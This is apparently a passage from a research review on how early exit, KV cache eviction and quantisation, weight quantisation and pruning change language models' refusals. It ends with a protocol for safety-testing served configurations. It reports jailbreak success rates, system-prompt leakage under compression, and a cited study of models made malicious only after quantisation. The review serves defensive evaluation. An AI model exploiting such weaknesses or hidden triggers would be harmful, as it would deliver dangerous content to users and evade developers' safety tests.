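Ordinary safety training corrects only the last loop's output. Azizi and colleagues compared this with two alternatives on Ouro-1.4B. One corrected the output of every loop, weighting each loop by how likely the exit gate was to stop there. The other corrected the output of one loop, picked at random for each training example. All three methods used LoRA and the same 2,400 examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals.

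All three methods reduced the harmful-response rate at one loop from 27.0% to below 1%. They differed in how many harmless requests the model refused:

| Safety training | Refusal gap, one loop | False refusals, one loop | Refusal gap, two loops | False refusals, two loops | Maths accuracy, full depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 26.4 points | 40.0% | 56.5 points | 15.1% | 78.3% |
| Last loop | 11.8 points | 86.5% | 53.9 points | 44.9% | 80.0% |
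| Weighted by exit gate | 6.6 points | 92.6% | 61.2 points | 37.3% | 84.2% |
| Random loop | 39.9 points | 58.5% | 70.1 points | 27.5% | 78.3% |

Random-loop training worked best, and the result held across three random seeds. The refusal gap at one loop was between 37.1 and 52.0 points, compared with 2.4 to 11.8 points for last-loop training. But the trained model refused 58.5% of harmless requests, which is too many for practical use. Two loops is a more realistic setting, and the training still nearly doubled false refusals there compared with the released model.

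The training also gave some protection against jailbreaks it did not include. With the strongest template, the highest harmful-response rate at any depth fell from 72.1% to 23.3% with random-loop training and to 15.5% with last-loop training. The rate was lower with last-loop training partly because that model refused more requests in general. Under the same template, it refused 53.8% of harmless requests at full depth, compared with 37.6% for the random-loop model and 13.4% for the released model.

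On Huginn, the advantage of random-loop training is less clear. Random-loop training kept the harmful-response rate at or below 4.0% at every depth from one to 32 loops, whereas last-loop training allowed 19.4% at four loops. But the model trained with random loops was also worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Its refusal gap was smaller than with last-loop training at every tested depth from four loops upwards, for instance 37.9 points against 45.3 at four loops.

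Wang and colleagues also tried to train all depths together using DPO, a method that makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Averaging its loss over all four loops did not help. The average attack success rate on Ouro-1.4B was 21.9%, against 21.1% when they trained only the last loop. This doesn't really contradict the random-loop result, where the benefit was fewer false refusals, not fewer harmful answers. Wang and colleagues don't report false refusals for the averaged version.

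Their own method, SafeBridge, changes both the model and the training. Each loop from the second to the fourth gets its own small adjustments to the shared layers, about 0.02% more parameters in total. The state after the second loop also feeds directly into later loops, because that loop had often been safer. During training, labels tell the model whether each answer is safe, and the loop with the largest loss gets extra weight. For losses $w_d$ at the three loops, this part of the training uses

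$$\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{3}\sum_{d=2}^{4} e^{w_d/\tau}\right)$$

with $\tau = 0.1$. If the losses are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, an ordinary average gives 0.4, but this formula gives about 0.69. Two safe loops can therefore do less to hide an unsafe one.

Compared with the released models, SafeBridge reduced the average attack success rate from 50.4% to 4.6% on Ouro-1.4B and from 65.7% to 9.9% on Ouro-2.6B. Accuracy on maths, general knowledge and programming did not fall. The safety labels seem to have mattered most. In a smaller test on JailbreakBench, leaving out the part of the training that used them raised the average attack success rate from 4.4% to 20.8%.

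Two features of the experiment probably make SafeBridge look more effective than it is. First, Wang and colleagues seem to have designed the attacks for the released models and reused them on the retrained ones, so the results don't show how SafeBridge would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. Second, the comparison models had learned to outline an intended answer and then check whether it was safe. In one published example, such a model outlined a plan, decided it was unsafe and refused, but the judge still counted the attack as a success.

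False refusals are a problem here too. On harmless XSTest questions that sound dangerous, SafeBridge refused 6.0% at four loops, less than the released Ouro-1.4B's 10.0%. At two loops, SafeBridge resisted these attacks but refused 51.6% of the harmless questions, compared with 7.6% for the released model.

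## Cache compression, quantisation and pruning

Early exit, layer skipping and shorter loops save computation by running less of the model for each token, but other ways to save are much more common. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, describe low-precision storage of the KV cache as standard practice, and developers often release open models with their weights rounded to 4 bits. Most of these methods still run every token through every layer, so missing late layers can't explain a lost refusal. Instead, the model loses some of the earlier text, some of the precision of its stored numbers, or some of its weights. A test of one method is therefore weak evidence about the others, and about early exit.

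### Dropping tokens from the cache

The KV cache grows with every token, and in long conversations it becomes the main demand on memory. Eviction deletes the keys and values of some earlier tokens, so later tokens can no longer attend to them. The eviction policy is the rule for choosing which ones to delete. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, and SnapKV keeps those that the last few tokens of the prompt attend to most.

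None of these policies checks whether a token belongs to a safety instruction. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tests how compression affects such instructions in the system prompt. Operators have good reason to compress the system prompt, because the same one precedes every conversation.

Their system prompts contained a "defence", which told the model not to reveal its instructions, and a "directive", which gave it a task with a checkable result. The researchers compressed only the system prompt, using five eviction policies on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They then asked the model to repeat its instructions and measured how much of the directive appeared in the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

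With little compression, the models mostly kept the directive secret. With more compression, they leaked it while still following it well. At very high compression, they leaked less because they had lost the text to leak. An operator who checked only whether the models still followed the directive would have missed the leakage.

The main cause is that some policies delete far more of one instruction than of another. Suppose a 100-token defence comes before a 100-token directive, and the cache has room for 100 tokens. StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and the last 96, so the model can attend to 4% of the defence and 96% of the directive. Putting the defence last did not solve the problem, because the models then followed the directive much less well, and the effect on leakage varied with the policy and the model.

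Chen, Geh and colleagues tried two repairs. "Fair" eviction gives each instruction a share of the cache in proportion to its length, so in the example the model would keep about half of each. Whitelisting protects the key sentence of the defence from deletion. They scored each repair as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{gain in directive accuracy}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{fall in leakage})$$

A score of 0.22 could mean, for example, that leakage fell by 0.44 while accuracy stayed the same. These are the averages when the policies deleted 40% to 70% of the cache:

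| Policy | Fair, Llama 3 | Fair, Qwen2.5 | Whitelist, Llama 3 | Whitelist, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| SnapKV | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| TOVA | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| H2O | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| K-Norm | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The repairs helped StreamingLLM a lot, but several of the smaller gains are within the paper's margins of error. Treating the two instructions equally is also not enough to prevent leaks. K-Norm, which chooses tokens by the size of their keys, already treated the instructions almost equally, but it leaked a lot because it deleted the wrong tokens.

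Leaking a system prompt does less damage than giving harmful instructions, but compression could remove other rules from the cache in the same way, such as one against giving medical or legal advice. Losing parts of the system prompt could also affect refusals in general, because Llama 2 7B's default system prompt still prevented many harmful answers after Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction.

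### Trained refusals survive eviction better

If cache eviction stops a model from attending to a rule in the system prompt, the model has little chance of following it, because the rule exists only as text. Trained refusals are in the weights, which eviction doesn't change.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, gave Qwen2.5 3B safety instructions, then 2,048 tokens of harmless filler, then a harmful request. After prefill, they kept only the first four tokens and the last 30% of the cache. This removed nearly all of the safety instructions but kept the request. The model refused 99.0% of 200 requests with the full cache and 99.5% with the reduced one, as measured by a trained classifier, although a simple keyword count showed a large drop in refusals. On a different set of 200 requests, taken from HarmBench, the refusal rate measured by the classifier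 fell slightly, from 97.0% to 92.5%.

The timing of the eviction probably helped, because the model processed the whole prompt with its full cache before losing any of it. Similarly, FlexiDepth kept most of its refusals when it ran every layer during prefill.

Other researchers have found more damage. According to Chen, Zhou and colleagues, Gupta found in *The Safety Tax of Cache Compression* (2025) that eviction made a model less safe, and that protecting the tokens of its safety policy reduced this effect. In *When Efficiency Meets Safety* (2026), Ma and colleagues studied jailbreaks under several compression methods and proposed a safer method, Safe-CAM.

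### AnchorKV and what its repair removes

FastKV is a compression method that resembles early exit because it runs all the prompt tokens through the first part of the model but only a selected share of them through the later layers. The most recent tokens always continue to the later layers, including the one from which the model predicts the first word of its answer.

*AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) tested FastKV on Llama 3.1 8B with a quarter of the tokens kept, using AdvPrompter, an attack in which a language model learns to write readable jailbreaks. When Llama itself wrote the jailbreaks, the attack success rate rose from 44.0% with the full cache to 50.6% with FastKV. When Mistral NeMo wrote them, it rose from 29.9% to 63.2%. These are averages over ten runs, and in the Mistral test the results with the full cache and with FastKV barely overlapped.

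Compression doesn't always have this effect. Ni and Lao cite work by Jiang and colleagues (2024) in which SnapKV barely changed the success of two other automated attacks. Jiang and colleagues also built RobustKV, a defence that evicts the tokens that get the least attention. They had noticed that the harmful request inside a jailbreak tends to get less attention than the text around it, so evicting these tokens tends to delete the request.

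AnchorKV changes how FastKV selects tokens. To build it, Ni and Lao averaged the keys at layer 15 for harmful prompts and for harmless rewrites of them, and took the difference, much as Arditi and colleagues did to find the refusal direction. On 208 new prompts, the resulting direction separated harmful from harmless with an AUROC of 0.996. FastKV normally ranks each token $t$ by an attention score, $a_t$. AnchorKV subtracts a penalty:

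$$\text{score}_t = a_t - \lambda\,\bar{a}\,h_t$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average attention score, $h_t$ is how far the token's key lies beyond a threshold in the harmful direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a token with an average attention score of 1 and an $h_t$ of 0.05, a $\lambda$ of 10 lowers the score to 0.5. The first four tokens and the 30% with the highest attention scores are exempt from the penalty.

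The results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. With its full cache, the model scored 49.2 on LongBench, a set of 16 tasks with long texts.

| Penalty strength, $\lambda$ | Attack success rate | LongBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain FastKV) | 68% | 47.6 |
| 0.3 | 34% | 47.6 |
| 1 | 15% | 47.5 |
| 10 | 13% | 46.6 |
| 100 | 55% | 44.8 |
| 300 | 78% | 43.7 |

At the best setting, AnchorKV cut attack success from 68% to 13% and lowered the LongBench score by about one point, a smaller drop than FastKV had caused.

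It is unclear why AnchorKV works. Ni and Lao suggest that FastKV weakens refusals by dropping the harmful words, which leaves the later layers with too little evidence to refuse. But AnchorKV's penalty makes the model more likely to drop those words, so if this explanation were right, the penalty should have made the problem worse. AnchorKV seems more likely to work like RobustKV, by removing so much of the request that the model can't fulfil it. That would also explain how attack success could fall well below the 29.9% average for the full cache, since restoring the original refusals alone would not lower it that far.

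The scoring adds to the doubt because Ni and Lao counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. At the strongest penalty, the model may have lost so much of the prompt that it wrote irrelevant text, which would still count as a success. They also did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous, so AnchorKV's false refusal rate is unknown. All the results come from one model, and those in the table come from a single run.

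### Storing the cache in fewer bits

Quantisation keeps every token but stores its numbers less precisely. A cache normally uses 16 bits per number. With 4 bits, each number can take only 16 values, so the system spaces these values evenly across the range it has to cover and rounds each number to the nearest one.

The rounding can wipe out small signals. Suppose one channel, meaning one position in the keys, ranges from −15 to 15. With 16 levels, each step is 2 wide. If another channel varies only between 0.1 and 0.9 and shares the same scale, all its values round to the same number. With its own scale, it could use all 16 levels.

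Xu and colleagues tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and left the weights at 16 bits. Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance once the cache is quantised. WildGuard judged the answers. For nine models, they also tested a repair, in which they either kept some layers' caches at 16 bits or gave each group of 64 channels its own scale:

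| Model | Bits | Refusals lost | Repair | Refusals lost after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 90.3% | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 1.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 15.2% | Groups of 64 | 7.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4 | 10.2% | Groups of 64 | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 0.8% | Groups of 64 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3 | 51.6% | Groups of 64 | 7.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.8% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 6.9% |
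| Yi-1.5 9B | 3 | 19.9% | Groups of 64 | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 91.8% | Groups of 64 | 2.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2 | 46.2% | Groups of 64 | 2.5% |

No single bit width was safe for all models. Qwen2.5 7B failed at 6 bits. Gemma 2 lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2. In some cases larger models failed only at lower bit widths than smaller ones, but Qwen2.5 72B still lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits.

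The paper's central claim is that the loss is silent, meaning that ordinary quality checks miss it. This holds for Mistral 7B, which lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. But any basic test would have caught the damage to Qwen2.5 7B, which has the most dramatic figure in the table. At 6 bits, its perplexity was already 1,803 times the original, and the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. Many of its lost refusals may also have been broken text that the judge did not recognise as a refusal, as may have happened with ShortGPT and LaCo.

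The measure also counts only refusals that become compliant answers, not the reverse. If rounding turned 15 refusals into compliant answers and 15 compliant answers into refusals, the refusal rate would stay the same, but the measure would record 15 losses. At very low precision, models do seem to lose the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5 9B lost 54.9% of its refusals of unsafe XSTest requests, while its false refusals rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

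The most useful results for operators come from vLLM. Its 8-bit cache uses floating-point formats, which use some of the bits to cover a wide range, leaving fewer for precision. Qwen2.5 7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with the coarser format and 7.1% with the finer one. With evenly spaced 8-bit steps, which Xu and colleagues simulated, the loss was only 0.2%. "8-bit cache" is therefore too imprecise to describe what a safety test covered. In a workshop version of their paper, Xu and colleagues call cache quantisation a production default in vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and SGLang.

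Speculative decoding does not protect against damage to the model that checks the draft, because it reproduces that model's answers. When the checking model used Qwen's 4-bit cache, the refusal rate fell from 63.2% to zero.

### Why the cache damage differs from early exit

Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to refusal's dependence on a small number of directions. Perplexity reflects the whole internal state, so it can stay nearly constant while noise overwhelms a few weak directions. For example, if the signal across the whole state is 1,000 times as strong as the rounding noise, but the refusal directions carry a hundredth of the average energy, then the signal in those directions is only 10 times as strong as the noise.

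Whether finer rounding helps depends on which channels carry the refusal. The paper's test for this is called per-channel reduction. The researchers find the layer where quantisation does the most damage, then compare the refusals lost with one scale for the whole layer and with a separate scale for each channel:

$$\text{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss with separate scales}}{\text{loss with one scale}}$$

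A value near 1 means that refusal depends on channels with small values, which a shared scale had quantised too coarsely. Gemma 2 had a value of 1, and quantising in groups of 64 repaired almost all the damage. Qwen2.5 7B had a value of 0.55, and the same grouping hardly helped, leaving losses at 88.2%. Keeping the first two layers at 16 bits worked because most of the damage came from those layers.

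Xu and colleagues report that the test identified a helpful repair for all nine models in the table, and for a tenth model from a new family. The size of the benefit is harder to predict. Mistral 7B scored 0.77, yet its repair recovered only about half of the lost refusals. For Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.70, grouping the channels increased the losses by 46% in one test at low precision.

The damage comes from very different layers than in early exit. The researchers quantised one layer at a time to 3 bits, and Qwen2.5 7B lost 68.8% of its refusals when they quantised layer 0 (the first). The most sensitive layer was layer 1 in Gemma 2 and DeepSeek, and layer 3 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Almost no early-exit system skips layers this early. Some models differed. In Yi-1.5 9B, the most sensitive layer was layer 31 of 48, and quantising any one of 33 layers removed more than 10% of refusals.

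A model could therefore still refuse harmful requests when it exits after layer 20 but stop refusing them with a 4-bit cache, because the rounding damages keys in the first layers. Llama 3 8B may show the opposite pattern. FlexiDepth, which is built on that model, gave far more harmful answers under jailbreaks, while the closely related Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed with a 4-bit cache. The two tests used different prompts, so their results are only roughly comparable.

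### Rounding the weights

Weight quantisation rounds the numbers learned in training rather than those computed from the conversation. It happens once, before anyone uses the model, and slightly alters the output of every layer for every token.

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), by Hong and colleagues, was an early study of the subject and examined both quantisation and pruning. Ni and Lao summarise its finding as being that aggressive compression can make a model less safe even when its accuracy holds. *Q-resafe* (2025) covers four categories of weight quantisation and three kinds of calibration data, the sample text that some methods use to decide how to round the weights. According to Xu and colleagues, safety declined consistently across its 66 quantised models. *Q-resafe* also introduces a patch to restore safety lost in quantisation.

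Newer results are less uniform. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) compares an original model with its INT8, INT4 and AWQ quantised versions. INT8 uses 8 bits per weight and INT4 uses 4. AWQ usually also uses 4, but it adjusts the rounding to protect the weights that matter most for the model's typical activity.

| Weights | Harmful requests fulfilled | Deceptive answers | Explicit instructions followed | Success on everyday requests |
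|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.7% | 42.7% | 83.3% | 66.0% |
| INT8 | 13.3% | 47.0% | 80.3% | 62.7% |
| AWQ | 11.0% | 45.3% | 77.7% | 62.3% |
| INT4 | 19.0% | 53.7% | 82.3% | 57.7% |

INT4 raised the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, while INT8 and AWQ lowered it slightly. The figures are consistent with samples of 300 prompts, which would mean that harmful answers rose from 44 to 57 under INT4. Chance could explain a difference of that size between separate samples, but it is much less likely to explain the rise in deceptive answers from 128 to 161.

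INT4 followed explicit instructions almost as well as the original but was the least safe of the three, so an operator relying on a test of explicit instructions would have chosen the wrong version. AWQ gave the fewest harmful answers but followed explicit instructions least well, so some of its apparent safety may reflect lost ability.

The effect on false refusals also varies between models. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports how often three small models refused harmless prompts before and after 4-bit quantisation:

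| Model | XSTest, original | XSTest, 4-bit | WildJailbreak, original | WildJailbreak, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.0% | 19.6% | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.2% | 16.8% | 9.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 17.6% | 18.8% | 21.0% | 12.4% |

On the disguised but harmless WildJailbreak prompts, quantisation made Llama refuse more and Qwen3 refuse less. The Qwen3 change is the clearest in the table, with 21 refusals lost and 3 gained.

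On XSTest, the original Llama model refused 43 of 250 harmless questions and the 4-bit version refused 42. But the 4-bit version no longer refused 15 of the original 43, and it refused 14 others that the original had not, so the two models treated 29 questions differently. A developer who compared only the totals would have concluded that quantisation had almost no effect.

Someone could also exploit weight quantisation. Xu and colleagues cite work by Egashira and colleagues (2024), who built models whose behaviour is malicious only after quantisation. A safety test of the full-precision version would miss this.

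### Removing weights

Pruning removes some of a model's weights. Static pruning removes the same weights for every prompt, while dynamic pruning removes a different set depending on the prompt. Studies have found that models can refuse either more or less often after pruning.

The main evidence of harm comes from *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, which found that models refused less often under ordinary dynamic pruning. In *Pruning for Protection* (2024), however, Hasan, Rugina and Wang found that moderate static pruning made Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna and Mistral models more resistant to jailbreaks without further training. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) also reports safer behaviour after pruning.

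The choice of which weights to prune probably explains much of the difference. Dynamic pruning responds to the prompt, so a jailbreak can influence which parts of the model run. *Pruning for Protection* removes weights that contribute little to the model's normal activity, so an attacker has no such influence. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* looks for the weights behind unsafe answers and removes them to make the model safer. A developer who prunes only for efficiency can't expect the same result.

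The studies also measure different things. A pruned model might resist a jailbreak because it no longer follows an elaborate role-play well, which wouldn't necessarily make it better at refusing plain requests.

### Several methods at once

A real service may combine several of these methods, but few researchers have tested combinations. Chen, Zhou and colleagues repeated their eviction test on Qwen2.5 3B with 4-bit weights. When they reduced the cache, the number of refusals counted by the classifier fell from 199 out of 200 to 194. With 16-bit weights, it had risen from 198 to 199. The reported p-value of 0.0625 implies that all five changes in the 4-bit model were lost refusals, since 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. Combining the two methods may reduce refusals more than eviction alone does, but five changed answers are too few to be sure.

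There seem to be no published tests of refusals in a model that combines early exit with a quantised cache. The two could well interact, because many early-exit systems fill gaps in the cache with approximate keys and values, and rounding an approximate key adds a second error to the first. Xu and colleagues found that rounding the keys accounted for at least 76% of the lost refusals in eight of nine models. River-LLM combines early exit with rounded weights, but its effect on refusals is unknown.

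The table sets out the results for each method on its own:

| Method | What changes | Safety effect measured | Models | Consistent direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction, system prompt | Later tokens can't attend to parts of the instructions | Leaked instructions | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 14B | Mostly: leakage rises, then falls at very high compression |
| Eviction after prefill | Later tokens can't attend to most of the prompt | Refusals of plain harmful requests | Qwen2.5 3B | Mostly: no change or a small loss |
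| FastKV | Most prompt tokens skip the later layers | Attack success rate | Llama 3.1 8B | Yes: higher with both attackers |
| Quantised cache | Keys and values lose precision | Refusals that turn into compliance | Eleven models, 3.8B to 72B | Yes at low enough precision, but the threshold runs from 6 bits to 2 |
| Quantised weights | Every layer changes slightly | Harmful answers, deception, false refusals | Includes Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B | No: varies with the method and the model |
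| Pruning | Some weights no longer contribute | Refusals under jailbreaks | Includes Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 | No: depends on which weights go |

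## How to test the safety of a model as it is served

With its KV cache rounded to 4 bits, Qwen2.5 7B lost nearly all its refusals and Llama 3.1 8B lost almost none. Results this uneven make it hard to infer from published tests how another model will behave with another exit rule or cache format. What users meet is a served configuration, meaning the model together with its exit rule, cache policy, precision and other settings. The argument for testing each one separately is:

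1. Developers train and test a model's refusals on one computation, normally the full-depth model.
2. An efficiency method changes that computation.
3. The accuracy tests that operators run on the changed model don't reliably reveal a change in its refusals.
4. Therefore, an operator who wants to know how the served model handles harmful requests has to test its refusals in that configuration.

The argument doesn't assume that efficiency methods make models less safe, only that their effect is hard to predict.

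The argument depends mostly on the third premise. With FlexiDepth, Llama 3 8B kept 98% of its MMLU score, but its harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak rose fivefold. There are counterexamples, such as rounding Qwen2.5 7B's cache, which caused obvious damage, but an operator can't know in advance which kind of case to expect. The first premise has exceptions too, since a developer who tests through the same service that customers use has tested the served configuration, at least as it was that day.

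Commercial operators do change models enough to affect test results. In *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compared 103 endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach hosted models) with its own reference copies of six open-weight models. Twenty-four endpoints scored significantly below the reference, mostly because they cut answers short, reasoned less or mishandled calls to software tools. The index tests tool use, hard academic questions and recall from long documents. It includes no harmful requests, so the 79 endpoints that matched the reference could still refuse more or less often than it does.

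Even the reference copies use efficiency methods. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists an 8-bit cache for three of the six models, although the firm serves each model at the highest recommended precision. An 8-bit floating-point cache removed between 7% and 30% of Qwen2.5 7B's refusals, depending on the format. These newer models may lose far fewer refusals, but their accuracy scores can't show whether they do.

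### Three objections

One objection is that there are too many configurations to test. A service with four depths, two cache formats and two weight precisions has 16 configurations, not counting different exit thresholds or server loads. An operator who tests only the shallowest and deepest settings could miss the most harmful one, since Ouro-1.4B was most harmful at two loops out of four.

However, an operator needs to test only the configurations it offers, and a basic test takes little computation. Suppose each of the 16 configurations answers 550 harmful and 550 harmless requests, with 500 tokens per answer. A server generating 2,000 tokens a second would produce the resulting 8.8 million tokens in about 73 minutes. Automated attacks need far more computation, so an operator might test a few fixed jailbreak templates on every configuration and run automated attacks only on those that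 handle most of the traffic or look weakest.

Some benchmarks may also be unnecessary. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, analyses eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models and notes that such benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily. But benchmarks that correlate across different models may not correlate across a model and its own shortened versions.

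Input and output filters would catch many of the harmful answers that early exit lets through, but not all of them. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 4% of harmful requests, and the filters miss a tenth of those answers. Then 0.4% of harmful requests get a harmful answer past the filters. If early exit raises the model's rate to 20%, that figure rises to 2%, so five times as many harmful answers get through. The real increase could be larger, because a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the filters.

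Some filters, such as the activation classifiers OpenAI added to GPT-5.6 to detect misuse for cyberattacks, read the model's internal state. Like the detector Sentinel, they work only if the model runs the layers they read. OpenAI has also continued to strengthen its models' refusals. In its tests with cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Operators should therefore test with the filters off, to see whether the model has changed, and with them on, to measure what reaches users. People who run open models themselves may have no filters.

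The last objection, that a method with a proof of equal output needs no new safety test, is largely right for exact speculative decoding, where a test of the software can replace a full safety test. The operator runs the same prompts with and without the draft model under greedy decoding and compares the tokens. Differences too large for rounding to explain would suggest a bug or a relaxed acceptance rule. The model that checks the draft still needs its own safety test, run with the cache and precision used in deployment.

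### Refusals that a keyword list misses

A safety test can also fail at the scoring stage. Chen, Zhou and colleagues scored the same answers from Qwen2.5 3B with three judges, before and after deleting about 70% of the cache. These are the shares of 200 harmful requests that each judge counted as refused:

| Judge | Full cache | Reduced cache |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 98.0% | 80.5% |
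| HarmBench's trained classifier | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B as a judge | 95.0% | 95.5% |

A developer who used only the phrase list would have reported a serious loss of safety, but the other two judges found no loss. A human annotator read 56 answers on which the phrase list and the classifier disagreed, and sided with the classifier on 53 of them (94.6%). In 51 cases, the model had declined to help without using a standard refusal phrase, which the researchers call a soft refusal. For example, a model might talk only about the dangers of what the user wants to do.

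The drop in the keyword count depended on the setting. There was no drop with SnapKV or when the prompt had no filler text before the request, and the drop was only 3 points with 512 tokens of filler instead of 2,048. In Llama 3.2 3B with 4-bit weights, however, the keyword count fell from 96% to 39% while the classifier stayed at 100%.

The count fell by 20 points even when the prompt had no safety instructions, so losing those instructions from the cache can't fully explain the drop. Keeping the first 64 tokens instead of the first four raised the count from 80.5% to 87.5%. Deleting early tokens seems to change how the model words a refusal more than whether it refuses.

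That conclusion is less certain for other prompts. On the official HarmBench requests, the drop measured by the classifier was statistically significant and as large as the drop in the keyword count, so the model may actually have refused fewer of those requests.

The human check also has gaps. The annotator read only the answers on which the two judges disagreed, so any answer that both judges got wrong went unnoticed. A second person labelled 30 of the answers and agreed with the first on 28. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.634. These figures fit one person counting 26 refusals and the other 28, so the sample contained very few answers that either labelled as anything else. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they would agree on harmful answers.

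Trained judges make mistakes too, as when Llama Guard classed a single Cyrillic letter as unsafe. Using two different judges helps only if someone reads the answers they disagree on and a random sample of the answers they agree on.

Output limits can distort a test whichever judge scores it. Artificial Analysis found that at two endpoints for GLM-5.3 Flash, about half the responses to hard academic questions reached a limit of roughly 32,000 tokens before giving an answer. In a safety test, a judge might count a response cut off this way as harmless even though the model was about to comply, or miss a refusal that the model had not yet written.

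### A test protocol

An operator could test a served configuration in these steps:

1. Record every setting that could change the answers, including the exit rule, weight precision, cache format, decoding method, output limit, system prompt and filters. Artificial Analysis publishes much of this for its reference copies, which makes its methodology a useful template.
2. Run the same prompts at full depth and at every depth on offer, with all other settings unchanged. Then run them in the complete served configuration under realistic load, since some exit rules let other users' requests affect the result. If only the last run goes badly, depth alone is not the cause.
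3. Include harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones. *FORTRESS* (2025), a test set on national security and public safety, pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless version. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists another 450 suitable prompts.
4. Start with plain requests, then add fixed jailbreak templates, then attacks optimised separately for each depth. If the service switches between depths, count an attack as successful when it works at any of them.
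5. Let the model finish its answers, and report how many still reach the output limit.
6. Check for repetition and incoherent text, as Azizi and colleagues did with their filter. Report the results before and after removing broken answers, because a configuration that produces a lot of them has a problem of its own.
7. Score every answer with a trained classifier and with a judge that follows a written rubric. Scale Labs describes rubrics of four to seven yes-or-no questions for each FORTRESS prompt. A rubric can ask whether the answer contains a particular piece of dangerous information, so a soft refusal doesn't need a standard phrase to pass.
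8. Report the harmful-response rate, false refusals and attack success separately for each depth. Also report how many individual prompts changed from a refusal to a harmful answer, and how many changed the other way.

An outside tester usually can't turn off early exit in a model that is already in use, so the full-depth run may be the hardest part of the test. The operator would have to provide a full-depth endpoint or do that run itself.

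### How many prompts are enough

The number of prompts depends on the size of the change the operator wants to detect. Suppose full depth and early exit each get a separate sample of $n$ harmful requests, with true harmful-response rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$ and an average of $\bar p$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

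Detecting a rise from 4% to 8% takes about 550 requests per configuration. Detecting a rise from 8% to 42%, roughly what FlexiDepth caused on WildJailbreak, takes only about 25, or a few more with an exact test. A small test can therefore rule out a large rise but could miss a doubling of a low rate. With the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a test could reliably detect a rise from 4% only if the rate reached about 16%.

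Testing both configurations on the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed. Some prompts are much more likely than others to get a harmful answer, and with separate samples, one configuration may receive more of these by chance. Using the same prompts removes this source of error. Only prompts that get a harmful answer from one configuration but not the other then count as evidence of a difference in safety.

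Let $b$ be the share of requests that change from safe to harmful under early exit, and $c$ the share that change from harmful to safe. The harmful-response rate then rises by $b-c$, and the number of requests needed is about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{b+c} + 0.84\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\right)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

For the same rise from 4% to 8%, the number depends on how many requests change in each direction:

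| Safe to harmful | Harmful to safe | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 194 |
| 5% | 1% | 292 |
| 7.7% | 3.7% | 555 |

In the last row, the two configurations fail on unrelated requests, so pairing does not help. The middle row seems more realistic for two versions of one model. In that case, the paired test needs 292 requests and 584 answers, compared with about 1,100 answers for separate samples. The 500 public FORTRESS prompts would be enough for the paired test but slightly too few for the unpaired one.

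Testing many configurations raises the chance of a false alarm. If an operator compared 15 shortened configurations with the full model and none had really changed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 54%, assuming independent comparisons with a 5% false-alarm rate each. When a configuration looks worse, repeating the test with new prompts would remove most false alarms. Even if 550 requests produce no harmful answers, the true rate could still be about 0.5%.

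### What developers and testers disclose

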